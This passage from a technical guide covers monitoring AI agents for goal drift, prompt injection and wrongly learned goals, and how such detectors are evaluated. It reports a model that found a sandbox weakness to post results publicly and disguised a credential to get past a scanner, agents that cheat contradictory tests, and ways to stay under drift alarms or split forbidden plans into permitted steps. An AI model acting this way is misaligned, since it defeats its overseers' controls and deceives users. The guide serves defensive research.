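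| Approved plan | Steps outside the plan | A fault in the plan | Necessary steps that nobody foresaw |
| Usual behaviour | A change in which tools the agent uses, and how often | A single harmful call among many normal ones; a goal that was wrong from the first step | An unusual but legitimate task |

Legitimate changes of task cause trouble for all three. If the user writes "now pay the two that are overdue" halfway through, a monitor that still uses the first message as its reference will treat the payments as drift. But if the monitor accepts a new task from anywhere in the conversation, a planted message can change the reference as easily as the user can. The program should therefore update the reference only from messages it can attribute to the user, and keep earlier limits in force, so that permission to pay two invoices does not cancel an instruction to leave the rest alone.

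In a multi-agent system, the reference has to include the overall task as well as each agent's role. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* describes verifier agents that keep rejecting results that already satisfy the task, because they give too much weight to their role of accepting only answers beyond doubt. A monitor that compared such a verifier only with its role would find nothing wrong, because the verifier is doing what the role describes.

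### Adding up small deviations

One way to detect slow change is a cumulative sum, a method from industrial quality control. At each step $t$, the monitor computes

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + d_t - k)$$

where $d_t$ is a score for how far the current step diverges from the request, $k$ is an allowance for normal variation, and $S_0 = 0$. The monitor raises an alarm when $S_t$ passes a chosen level. The maximum with zero prevents a long run of good behaviour from building up credit that later deviations could use.

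In this invented example, the allowance is 0.2, the alarm level is 1.0 and the assistant diverges by 0.35 at every step. A detector with a single-step threshold of 0.5 never fires. The cumulative sum grows by 0.15 a step, reaches 0.90 at step six and passes the alarm level at step seven with 1.05. If the divergence stays at 0.2 or less, the sum stays at zero however long the session lasts. An agent that alternates between 0.4 and 0 also avoids the alarm, because each step at 0 subtracts the 0.2 that the previous step added.

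The cumulative sum improves most on a single-step threshold when an agent stays at a moderate level of deviation. It helps less when the drift grows steadily. If the divergence starts at 0.05 and rises by 0.05 a step, the sum passes 1.0 at step ten, and the single-step threshold fires at step eleven.

Any bias in the score also accumulates. If the judge gives ordinary subtasks a divergence of 0.25 because their wording differs from the request, the sum grows by 0.05 a step and raises a false alarm at step 21 of every such session. A developer therefore has to set the allowance using harmless sessions of realistic length. When the user changes the task, the program has to reset both the sum and the reference. Otherwise, a new task with a divergence of 0.6 from the old request would trigger the alarm within three steps.

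Some long sessions fail abruptly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, discusses Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model fell into a loop in some runs and rarely recovered. These breakdowns showed no clear link to the agent's context window filling up, so a monitor could not predict them from the length of the conversation. A developer can catch abrupt changes sooner by keeping a single-step threshold alongside the cumulative sum.

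### How researchers have measured goal drift

Measuring drift in an experiment requires a task in which every action clearly serves one goal or another. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built a stock-trading simulation for this purpose. A language model managed a fictional firm's portfolio, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Some stocks suited one goal and some the other, so the researchers could measure drift from the agent's trades without asking it what its goal was.

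During the simulation, the agent received news stories and emails that favoured the other goal. An agent with the emissions goal might read that the fund's low returns were hurting pensioners. The messages never directly told the agent to change its goal, so an input scan for planted instructions would probably have passed them. Appeals to helpfulness or avoiding harm worked better than blunt demands.

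For drift through actions, the researchers compared each run with a baseline run without pressure:

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

Here $\phi$ is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in stocks matching its assigned goal. The label $b$ marks the baseline run, and $e$ marks the run under test. If the agent put 80% of its budget into matching stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2.

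The tests covered four models from 2024, with 20 random variations of each run. When the instructions only stated a profit goal, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. With an emissions goal, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Adding sentences that told the agent to pursue only its assigned goal and ignore the other one significantly reduced drift in every model.

Those sentences were not enough when the agent had to switch goals. In a second experiment, the agent first pursued profit, then had to notice that it had reached a target and return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after up to 64 steps, but in the hardest conditions it sometimes kept some of the profitable, high-emission stocks it already held.

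That failure was common. Across the models, drift through inaction was larger than drift through action. A monitor that reads only tool calls can miss drift through inaction, because a sale that never happens produces no call. To catch it, the monitor has to check the state of the work, such as what remains in the portfolio. For the mail assistant, it could check whether the requested summary exists after forty steps.

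Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so length alone did not explain it. When they replaced the agent's earlier responses with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense responses. They conclude that agents tend to continue the pattern of their earlier behaviour, but call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

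*Inherited Goal Drift*, the 2026 follow-up, used the same simulation with newer models. Its measure depends on what the agent holds at each step, not on everything it has bought so far:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{aligned}} - B_{\text{misaligned}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

An agent with three-quarters of its budget in matching stocks and one-quarter in the others scores 0.25. It can bring its score back to zero by correcting its portfolio, whereas the earlier measure kept counting its past purchases.

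The newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further over the next ten steps, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In the longer version of the goal-switching test, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered fully after a takeover. Most of the others recognised the correct goal and invested new money to match it, but did not sell the old stocks.

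Asking an agent to state its goal is a weak test for drift. In the 2025 experiments, agents' stated goals had largely matched their behaviour, but several newer agents knew the goal and still failed to carry it out. A monitor should also measure the state of the work whenever one model takes over from another, because the new model can pick up drift from the transcript.

The follow-up also tested for the opposite error, in which an agent fails to follow a legitimate change. After 15 steps, the researchers changed the goal in the agent's instructions from profit to emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit.

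Results also varied with the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to prioritise insured patients over uninsured ones despite pressure to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered well from a takeover in this setting. Its drift score includes any departure from the instructions, even one that many people would think right. In both simulations, the agent chose between two opposed goals, and neither study tested models released in 2026. The studies show how drift can arise, but they cannot provide a drift rate for a deployed mail assistant.

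### A plan that changes as the task proceeds

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) bases its defence against prompt injection on a plan that a program draws up before the agent reads any untrusted text. The program then compares each call with the plan. The method for handling departures from the plan applies to gradual change as well as prompt injection, although DRIFT, despite its name, does not test for gradual change.

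DRIFT starts with a language model that reads only the user's request. The model plans the fewest tool calls the task should need, in order, and writes a checklist of parameters for each call. If the user asks for a flight from Paris to London, for example, a booking from London to New York fails the checklist even though the booking tool is in the plan.

A second model handles calls that depart from the plan. It sorts tools into those that only read information, those that change data and those that affect outside parties, for example by sending an email. DRIFT approves unplanned reading automatically. For the other two kinds, the model checks whether the call still fits what the user originally wanted, given the tool results so far. If the call fits, DRIFT runs it and adds it to the plan. Otherwise, the call needs the user's approval. A third model checks tool results and removes text that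 conflicts with the user's request.

Li and colleagues measured what each part adds, using GPT-4o mini on the AgentDojo benchmark:

| Configuration | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 37.7% | 32.3% | 1.5% |
| Plan with updates | 59.8% | 48.4% | 3.7% |
| Plan with updates and text removal | 58.5% | 47.9% | 1.3% |

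The fixed plan stopped nearly all the attacks, but it also stopped about four in ten of the tasks the agent would otherwise have completed. Updating the plan recovered most of those tasks and let a few more attacks through. A fixed plan did about as well as an updated one on tasks of one or two calls, but its success rate dropped sharply on tasks of three or more. A fixed plan would probably be unusable for a mail assistant that works for forty steps.

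Updating the plan can also let the agent drift. After the second model approves a call to flag urgent invoices, flagging becomes part of the plan, and DRIFT no longer treats it as a departure. DRIFT guards against a long series of such additions by having the model compare each one with the original request instead of the updated plan. The AgentDojo results can't show how well this works over a long session, because most of the tasks need fewer than three calls and the experiment measured resistance to planted attacks, not drift that occurs without one.

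Automatically approving reads is another weakness, because reading a confidential file can make a later, planned email dangerous. An agent can also cause harm while following the plan. In one of the researchers' own cases, an agent without the text-removal step called the right hotel-booking tools with the right parameters, but its final answer to the user repeated content planted in a review.

### Comparing an agent with its usual behaviour

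When there is no plan to check an agent's behaviour against, a monitor can learn what the agent normally does. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a governance system from the bank Barclays that includes such a detector. It keeps a separate baseline for each goal, because the same agent may properly use different tools to file invoices and to arrange travel. The baseline records how often the agent uses each tool, what kinds of events occur and in what order. The detector compares a sliding window of recent behaviour with the baseline for the current goal.

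For counts of events, it uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

$$JSD(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i + q_i}{2}$$

Here $p_i$ is the usual share of event $i$ and $q_i$ its recent share. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no events in common.

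Suppose the mail assistant's calls are normally 50% reading, 40% saving and 10% archiving. If the recent calls are 30% reading, 30% saving, 10% archiving and 30% payments, the divergence is about 0.17. If the assistant makes one payment in 40 calls and otherwise behaves as usual, the divergence is only about 0.01. The method is suited to detecting a broad change in the mix of calls, but a single unauthorised payment barely affects the score, so a rule or an action check has to catch it.

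MI9 allows for legitimate changes by letting an agent declare a new goal. It adopts a new baseline only if the declared change agrees with the agent's behaviour and with outside context. Otherwise, an agent could excuse any deviation by announcing a different goal. For a new agent with no history, MI9 borrows a baseline from agents with similar goals or starts with conservative thresholds. It also adjusts its thresholds to past variation, but if an agent's behaviour changes slowly enough, the changes may enter the record of what is normal.

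Wang and colleagues treat an unusual pattern as a risk factor rather than a violation in itself. Depending on the agent and the severity, MI9 may monitor the agent more closely, stop it from making new plans, restrict its tools or move it to an isolated environment where tools return simulated results. In their example, a trading agent takes unusually large positions although its goal hasn't changed, and MI9 limits its position size until a person reviews it.

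The evidence does not show that MI9's drift detector works. Versions of Google's Gemini model wrote the 1,033 synthetic scenarios used in the evaluation, produced the governance logs and scored the results. MI9 as a whole detected 99.81% of the violations, but the paper gives no separate result for drift detection, and its list of attack types has no category for drift. The paper also calculates the false-positive rate as the share of alarms that were false, not the share of harmless items that MI9 flagged, so a developer cannot use it to predict how often MI9 would interrupt normal work.

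### Permitted steps in a forbidden plan

A plan can break a rule without any drift if the violation is there from the start. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, AAAI Summer Symposium Series, 2026) describes requests that sound routine but lead an agent to combine permitted steps into a forbidden result. In one scenario, an employee asks for live customer figures on a cloud dashboard that board members can open on their own devices. The coordinating agent divides the work into extracting, reformatting and publishing the records. Each task is ordinary, but together they send personal data to an outside service without the approval that company policy requires.

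The researchers measure how well a plan $P$ escapes checks on its individual subtasks $T_i$ with a Fragmentation Score:

$$FS(P) = 1 - \max_i \max_c f_c(T_i)$$

where $f_c(T_i)$ is the score that classifier $c$ gives to subtask $T_i$. The highest score from any classifier on any subtask determines the result, so $FS = 1$ means that no classifier objected to any part of the plan. If each classifier blocks subtasks that score at least $\tau$, the whole plan gets through exactly when $FS > 1 - \tau$.

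The researchers designed 16 scenarios in finance, information security and human resources, and had a language model write the requests for 14 of them. GPT-OSS-20B then divided each request into three subtasks. All 14 plans had a Fragmentation Score of 1, and the researchers counted ten (71%) as confirmed policy violations. With requests the researchers wrote, the rate was 44%. When a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, did the planning, the rate was 36%, partly because it produced a plan for only nine of the requests.

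The paper states that every subtask passed six families of classifier, but its detailed results do not support this. The Fragmentation Score used only two of the six, and both passed all 42 subtasks. WildGuard, another of the six, flagged 16 of the 42, along with 7 of 24 subtasks from harmless plans. Prompt Guard flagged 11 of the 14 forbidden plans and all eight harmless ones. WildGuard and Prompt Guard therefore both flagged forbidden work, but failed to distinguish it from permitted work.

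Ahad and colleagues also ran a version of AlignmentCheck, Meta's test of whether an action fits the user's goal, on each subtask. Every subtask passed because each one advanced the request, so the monitor has to compare the plan with the organisation's policy instead.

Their plan-level verifier makes that comparison after the agent writes the plan and before any subtask starts. A language model, Mistral 7B, classifies the complete plan as "safe", "unsafe" or "uncertain", and must name the policy clause that the plan violates. Fixed rules also check for data leaving the organisation, retrieval of more data than the task needs, automatic deployment, and combinations of personal details that could identify someone. Together, the verifier and the rules detected all ten confirmed violations and flagged none of the eight harmless plans. The researchers conclude that checking the whole plan before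 it runs is necessary and sufficient to close the gap.

The verifier's perfect detection rate is largely a result of how confirmed violations were defined. A scenario counted as one only if the verifier had already rated the plan unsafe, so the verifier could not have missed any. A separate model had rated all 14 plans as likely violations, but the verifier was uncertain about four of them. If those four also broke policy, the verifier caught ten of 14. The result for the fixed rules is more informative because the definition did not depend on them. They caught nine of the ten confirmed violations and flagged none of the harmless plans.

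The sample would be too small to establish sufficiency even without this problem. With ten detections out of ten, a 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from 69% to 100%. With no false alarms among eight harmless plans, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 37%. The verifier also passed five permitted variants of the attack requests, and counting them lowers that upper limit to about 25%. The 95% interval for the 71% violation rate runs from 42% to 92%. All the plans had just three subtasks, and the agents were simulated through prompts instead of running in a real system.

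It is also doubtful that detecting these violations requires checking the whole plan. The researchers argue that no improved classifier could detect them one subtask at a time, but when they asked a language model to reason through the plans, it identified a violation within a single subtask in all 14 plans. They did not test systems that track sensitive data from step to step, which might have stopped the final publication while the plan was running. Checking the whole plan first is still sensible because it can also prevent the early steps, but the agent may change the plan once work begins, so a monitor is needed during execution too.

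### OpenAI's monitor for long-running models

OpenAI's July 2026 post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes failures that led the company to monitor whole sequences of actions. The failures occurred during limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one case, the model worked on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to prevent outside access, and then submitted the results there. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier.

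The model disregarded a limit on how to do the work but kept working on the benchmark, so a cumulative score based on distance from that topic might have stayed low throughout. A monitor therefore needs a separate list of the user's constraints and has to check the session against each one.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions from the computers that ran an evaluation. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then disguised the credential to get past the scanner, and openly said so. A check on the second attempt alone might find nothing unusual, but a monitor with the full record can connect it to the earlier block.

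OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It also found that its models retained instructions less well over long runs, and trained this model to retain them. The new monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

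OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, but the post gives no detection or false-positive rate. The replays were also inexact because the model did not always attempt the same thing again.

OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be of low severity. One was a command to end every process the model had permission to stop on a machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out. The low rating makes sense if severity depends on the outcome, but a monitor meant to intervene in time has to assess the attempted action.

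## Detecting a goal learned wrongly in training

A session monitor looks for change, but an agent that learned the wrong goal in training may behave consistently from its first step to its last. The mail assistant that archives unread messages is still pursuing the goal it learned, which was to empty inboxes. The user's mailbox is the first in which that goal differs from archiving finished mail. Researchers have produced this failure in games and something close to it in language-model agents, mostly by choosing test tasks in which the learned and intended goals lead to different behaviour.

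### Two goals that earn the same reward

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalises what happened in the simulated mailboxes: if a training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the other goal in new situations.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives two preconditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over, or it would simply fail when conditions change. There must also be a substitute goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it later. Most real tasks meet both preconditions, so the outcome depends largely on which goal is easier to learn. Substitutes are often simpler or give more frequent feedback. The mail assistant can confirm that an inbox is empty with one easy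 check, but it has to judge each message to know whether everything has been handled.

A simplified model shows how a small initial bias can decide between two equally rewarded goals. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a language model as a mixture of fixed ways of behaving, or policies, and assume that training changes only their weights. If policies $i$ and $j$ have weights $w_i$ and $w_j$ and earn the same reward $r$, it follows that

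$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_i}{w_j} = (w_i - w_j)(r - \bar{R})$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward of the whole mixture. As long as some worse policy remains, $r$ exceeds $\bar{R}$, and the policy that started with more weight pulls further ahead. Suppose the mail assistant begins training with a weight of 0.5 on emptying the inbox, 0.3 on archiving handled mail and 0.2 on doing nothing useful. Training the useless behaviour away also widens the lead of the wrong goal.

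The researchers then fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to act as either "Alice" or "Bob". Alice answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. The questions were identical under both labels. After reward training on A questions alone, accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on A questions and fell from 0.40 to zero on B questions. The model still had the knowledge it needed for the B questions, but it now almost always acted as Alice and refused them. Because the researchers deliberately built in both policies, the experiment shows that training can have this effect but not how often it does.

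### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the coin was the only source of reward, and in training it always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

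Some coins lie on the agent's route, so an agent that ignores them will still collect a fair number. The researchers therefore calculated how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. In a follow-up on the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The standard agent's greater skill at staying alive could explain the whole difference, so its score may not indicate even partial success.

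The agent might instead have learned to run to the wall, not simply to the right. To distinguish between these goals, the researchers made the end wall passable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it reached it. The researchers also found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, but a developer can use that remedy only after realising that the coin's position needs to vary.

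Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters and no reward training. Their prompt contained ten example dialogues in which the model asked for the values of exactly two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. Gopher still asked the right questions when there were one or three unknowns, but when the user asked for 6 + 2, which has none, it first asked for the value of 6. It then gave the correct answer, which showed that it could do the arithmetic. The examples fitted both the intended goal, "ask for what is missing", and an unintended one, "ask at least one question before answering", and Gopher's behaviour matched the unintended goal.

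### Experiments on language-model agents

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, tested whether reward training could teach an agent to call a tool for the wrong reason. They trained agents on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for running code. In each experiment, they added an irrelevant piece of text, or cue, to all the factual questions. They then gave each trained agent new mathematics problems with and without that cue. This table shows the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that they had not used in training:

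| Cue | Search rate with / without cue | Correct answers with / without cue |
|---|---|---|
| Label resembling a web-index entry | 40.1% / 0.9% | 83.0% / 84.4% |
| Label reading "reference" | 21.3% / 1.2% | 86.4% / 89.2% |
| Instruction to put the answer between tags | 9.5% / 0.0% | 81.6% / 93.4% |

Adding a cue raised the search rate by less than two points in agents trained without one. With the web-index label, needless searches rose by 39 points while accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only the answers would probably have missed the problem.

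The agents acquired the habit only for a tool they had learned to use well. During training they became much better at the factual questions but made little progress on the mathematics, and code-related cues attached to the mathematics problems caused little needless use of code. The meaning of the cue also mattered, as needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points when Yang and colleagues attached code-related cues to the factual questions. Searching whenever a label appears is a narrow habit, but it arises in the same way as a wrong goal, because training could not separate two explanations.

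A model could also learn a much broader substitute goal, which is to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. The grader is the program that scores the model's work in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety research group Apollo Research, calls pursuing this goal reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that follows the developer's intentions.

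The researchers separated these possibilities by changing what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second copy received documents with these preferences reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task.

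The experiment used checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. At an early checkpoint, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the other copy. At a late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%. On this task, the effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each version had been trained to please, but on three of four test sets the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The method also requires fine-tuning new copies of a model, so it cannot run before each tool call.

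*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written specification and told agents to follow the specification, so an agent could pass only by violating it. On real software problems, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with one wrong expected value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On a set of shorter problems, stricter instructions cut its pass rate from 92% to 1%. It is hard to attribute this behaviour to one fixed goal when a few sentences of instruction can nearly remove it.

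It is also unclear whether the o3 and GPT-5 results are goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense, which requires correct feedback in training. Neither experiment rules out that graders sometimes rewarded code that cheated, in which case the specification was partly at fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example of this kind of fault, in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but not at finding correct answers.

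### What runtime checks miss

None of these cases contains hostile text for an input scan to find. Even the label that triggered the needless searches was harmless.

A monitor that learns an agent's usual behaviour can treat behaviour that comes from a wrongly learned goal as normal. If an email assistant has emptied inboxes since its first day, the monitor's baseline includes frequent archiving. The monitor is then more likely to flag a session in which the assistant correctly leaves messages alone than one in which it wrongly archives them.

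A wrongly learned goal can also look like drift. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to collect apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, at the expense of apples. A monitor might flag this as the agent losing track of its task over a long session, although the agent had learned the behaviour in the short training episodes. A developer can test this by starting a new session in the same situation, here with no monsters left. If the agent behaves the same way, the length of the session was not the cause.

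An action check flags only calls that depart from the request, such as archiving unread mail. A needless web search during a mathematics problem is harder to flag because it is harmless and might help. Many actions also serve both the intended goal and the wrongly learned one, so the assistant can clear handled mail from a hundred inboxes without triggering the check.

Even when the check correctly stops a call, the call says little about its cause. The probability of a cause $c$ after observing an action $a$ is

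$$P(c \mid a) \propto P(a \mid c)\,P(c)$$

Overeagerness, an honest mistake, a planted instruction and a wrong goal could all lead the assistant to archive an unread message. If each were equally likely to produce that call, observing it would not change their relative probabilities. The three kinds of misaligned call in She et al. do not help distinguish these causes, because they describe how a call fails to fit the request, not what made the agent propose it.

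No published study appears to have measured the error rates of a runtime detector for goal misgeneralisation on agents that had learned a wrong goal. Process reward models score a model's individual reasoning steps. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence for these models comes mainly from mathematics and does not show that they can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over many steps.

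The closest available measurements are of cheating. Zhong and colleagues had language models monitor transcripts of successful cheating, and the monitors caught 86–89% of cases on the shorter problems but only 42–65% on the real software problems. One agent justified code that contradicted the specification as "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted the excuse. *EPISTEME* (2026) uses the shorter problems to test a check on the declared intent of tool calls. It counts a cheat as exposed if the agent admits it or if the effects of its action contradict what it declared. An agent with a wrong goal might not be exposed in either way, since the assistant could truthfully declare that it is archiving a message.

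### Blocking an action without knowing its cause

Anthropic's policy of blocking a dangerous action whatever its cause is right for a single call, because a deleted database is lost whatever the agent's reason for deleting it. But Anthropic tuned auto mode's classifier on real examples of overeager behaviour and honest mistakes. The published miss rates therefore do not show how well the classifier would stop an agent with a goal of its own.

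Without a diagnosis, the developer also does not know what to repair. If someone planted an instruction, the developer needs to remove the message that contains it and check who else received that message. If the assistant made an honest mistake, a clearer tool description may be enough. If the assistant learned in training to empty inboxes, every customer who uses the same model has the same problem, and the developer may have to withdraw or retrain the model.

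The cause of an error also affects what the agent does after a denial. An assistant that misread a message's status can correct itself when the denial explains the error. One that has learned to pursue an empty inbox may try another way to empty it, such as moving the message to a folder. A check that covers only archiving may not flag these alternatives.

### Testing with paired tasks

A developer can test which goal an agent has learned by building pairs of tasks that are as alike as possible. In one task, the intended goal and the suspected substitute call for the same action, and in the other they call for different actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term "distinguishing" for game levels where the two goals call for different actions. The paper also measures performance on ordinary levels and success at the substitute goal, to check that a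 low score is not simply due to incompetence.

For the mail assistant, the developer could prepare 100 mailboxes of twelve messages, each in two versions. The request is always to file the invoices and archive the mail that the user has already dealt with. In one version, the user has read and answered a particular message, so both goals call for archiving it. In the other, that message is unread, so the intended goal calls for leaving it and the substitute for archiving it. Everything else is identical. The counts here are invented:

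| What the assistant did with the message | Pairs | Goal that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Archived it when handled, left it when unread | 27 | Archive handled mail |
| Archived it in both versions | 69 | Empty the inbox |
| Left it in both versions | 2 | Neither |
| Archived it only when unread | 2 | Neither |

The assistant archived the handled message in 96 mailboxes, so it can do the job. It also archived the unread message in 71, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 79%. To check that the assistant could recognise unread mail, the developer asked it to list the unread messages in the same mailboxes, and it listed the correct one in 98.

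Two further comparisons narrow down the explanation. In the first, the developer runs the same pairs on the model from before its training in the simulated mailboxes. If that model archives handled mail just as reliably but archives the unread message in only 5 mailboxes, the later training probably caused the change. In the second, the developer puts the unread message in a side folder that the assistant also has to search for invoices. A goal of archiving everything it reads would lead the assistant to archive that message too, while a goal of emptying the inbox would not. If it archives the message in only 8 of 100 cases, the inbox explanation fits better. The passable wall in CoinRun separated two possible goals in the same way.

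Conflict tasks and ordinary tasks have to be equally difficult, because difficulty alone can affect the agent's choice. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on tasks that were easier in their original form, so comparing easy conflict tasks with hard ordinary ones would confuse the effect of difficulty with that of the agent's goal. Their prompts also had a large effect, so the wording should stay the same too.

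*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports an experiment with much of this structure. A language-model agent moved through a grid where it needed a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. This shows that the key influenced the agent, but not that training taught the agent to value keys, which would require a comparison from before training.

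The main limitation of paired tasks is that someone has to suspect the right substitute. A developer can start by listing what never changed in training. For the mail assistant, this might include session length, message language and the absence of unfinished mail. Shah and colleagues suggest measuring what fraction of these features lead to goal misgeneralisation when they vary at test time.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's and the user's preferences as a test and sided with the user for that reason. Realistic mailboxes reduce this risk but do not remove it.

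Once the test has identified the substitute, ordinary runtime checks become more useful. The developer can write a rule that blocks the agent from archiving unread mail without explicit permission, or give the action check each message's status. In principle, a program could also run a pair at runtime, much as MELON does for planted instructions, by changing the message's status to "handled" and rerunning the agent's last step. If the agent proposes the same call either way, the status probably did not influence it. Nobody seems to have tested this as a detector for learned goals.

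### What internal signals have shown

Activation probes might reveal a wrongly learned goal before the agent's actions do. The most relevant results, summarised by Højmark and colleagues, come from Anthropic's training of its Claude models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, an activation monitor found signs that the model was taking a grader into account, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. For Claude Fable 5, probes showed that the model's internal representations of environments differed depending on how easy the environments were to cheat. Suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

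These results do not show that a probe can detect a wrong goal before a tool call, because a model can take a grader into account and still do what the user wants. A probe for the mail assistant's fault would also need training examples from agents known to have the right or the wrong goal. The developer would first have to identify those agents with behavioural tests such as the paired mailboxes.

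Different parts of one system can also point to different goals. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated the reward still to come. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood beside the end wall, and the coin's presence made no significant difference. A detector that used only the critic's estimates would have found that the coin did not matter, but it would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall, when the actor in fact ran straight through it.

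## Measuring a detector and setting its threshold

An input scan, an action check and a session monitor all need the same kind of test, in which a mistake in an early step distorts every later figure. The developer defines the harmful event, collects harmful cases and similar harmless ones, and keeps whole sources of data out of training. The developer then fixes a false-positive rate that users can tolerate and counts the misses at that rate. Finally, the developer runs the complete agent with the detector in place and measures how many attacks succeed and how many tasks the agent finishes.

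### Defining the harmful event

Whether the agent was hijacked is hard to score because two people can read the same transcript and disagree, but a program can check whether an email containing the user's data went to an address she had not approved.

The definition must also specify whether a failed attempt counts. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests a defence that shows untrusted text to the model as an image, scores attacks both ways on the AgentDojo benchmark. Under strict scoring, an attack succeeds only if the agent achieves the attacker's goal with the required details. Relaxed scoring also counts a call to the attacker's chosen tool with wrong or missing details. If the mail assistant tried to forward the mailbox but mistyped the address, strict scoring would count the attack as a failure even though the attacker had taken control. The strict count is better for estimating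 damage, and the relaxed count is better for judging how often planted text influences the agent.

Evaluators need to decide how to classify borderline events before anyone looks at the results. *AuraForge* (2026), a study of security supervision for coding agents, traces some wrong test verdicts to unclear scope, such as whether a related bug counts when the original vulnerability report does not name it. For the mail assistant, a similar question is whether paying a genuine invoice twice counts as harm.

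A test that counts an attack as successful only when the agent obeys the attacker's instructions can miss real damage. Willison (2026) describes an attack on Claude Code by the security researcher Johann Rehberger in which harmful code ran even though the agent had followed no instruction from the attacker.

The developer also has to decide how to count a check that crashes or returns nonsense. Jing and colleagues kept failed and missing outputs in their totals. Dropping them would make an unreliable detector look better than it is.

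### Harmful cases and hard harmless cases

Real harmful actions make the best test cases, but they are scarce because an agent has to attempt something dangerous and someone has to notice. Synthetic cases can supplement them if the developer reports their results separately. Auto mode's classifier missed 17% of real overeager actions and 5.7% of synthetic attempts to steal data, so an average would understate the first rate and overstate the second.

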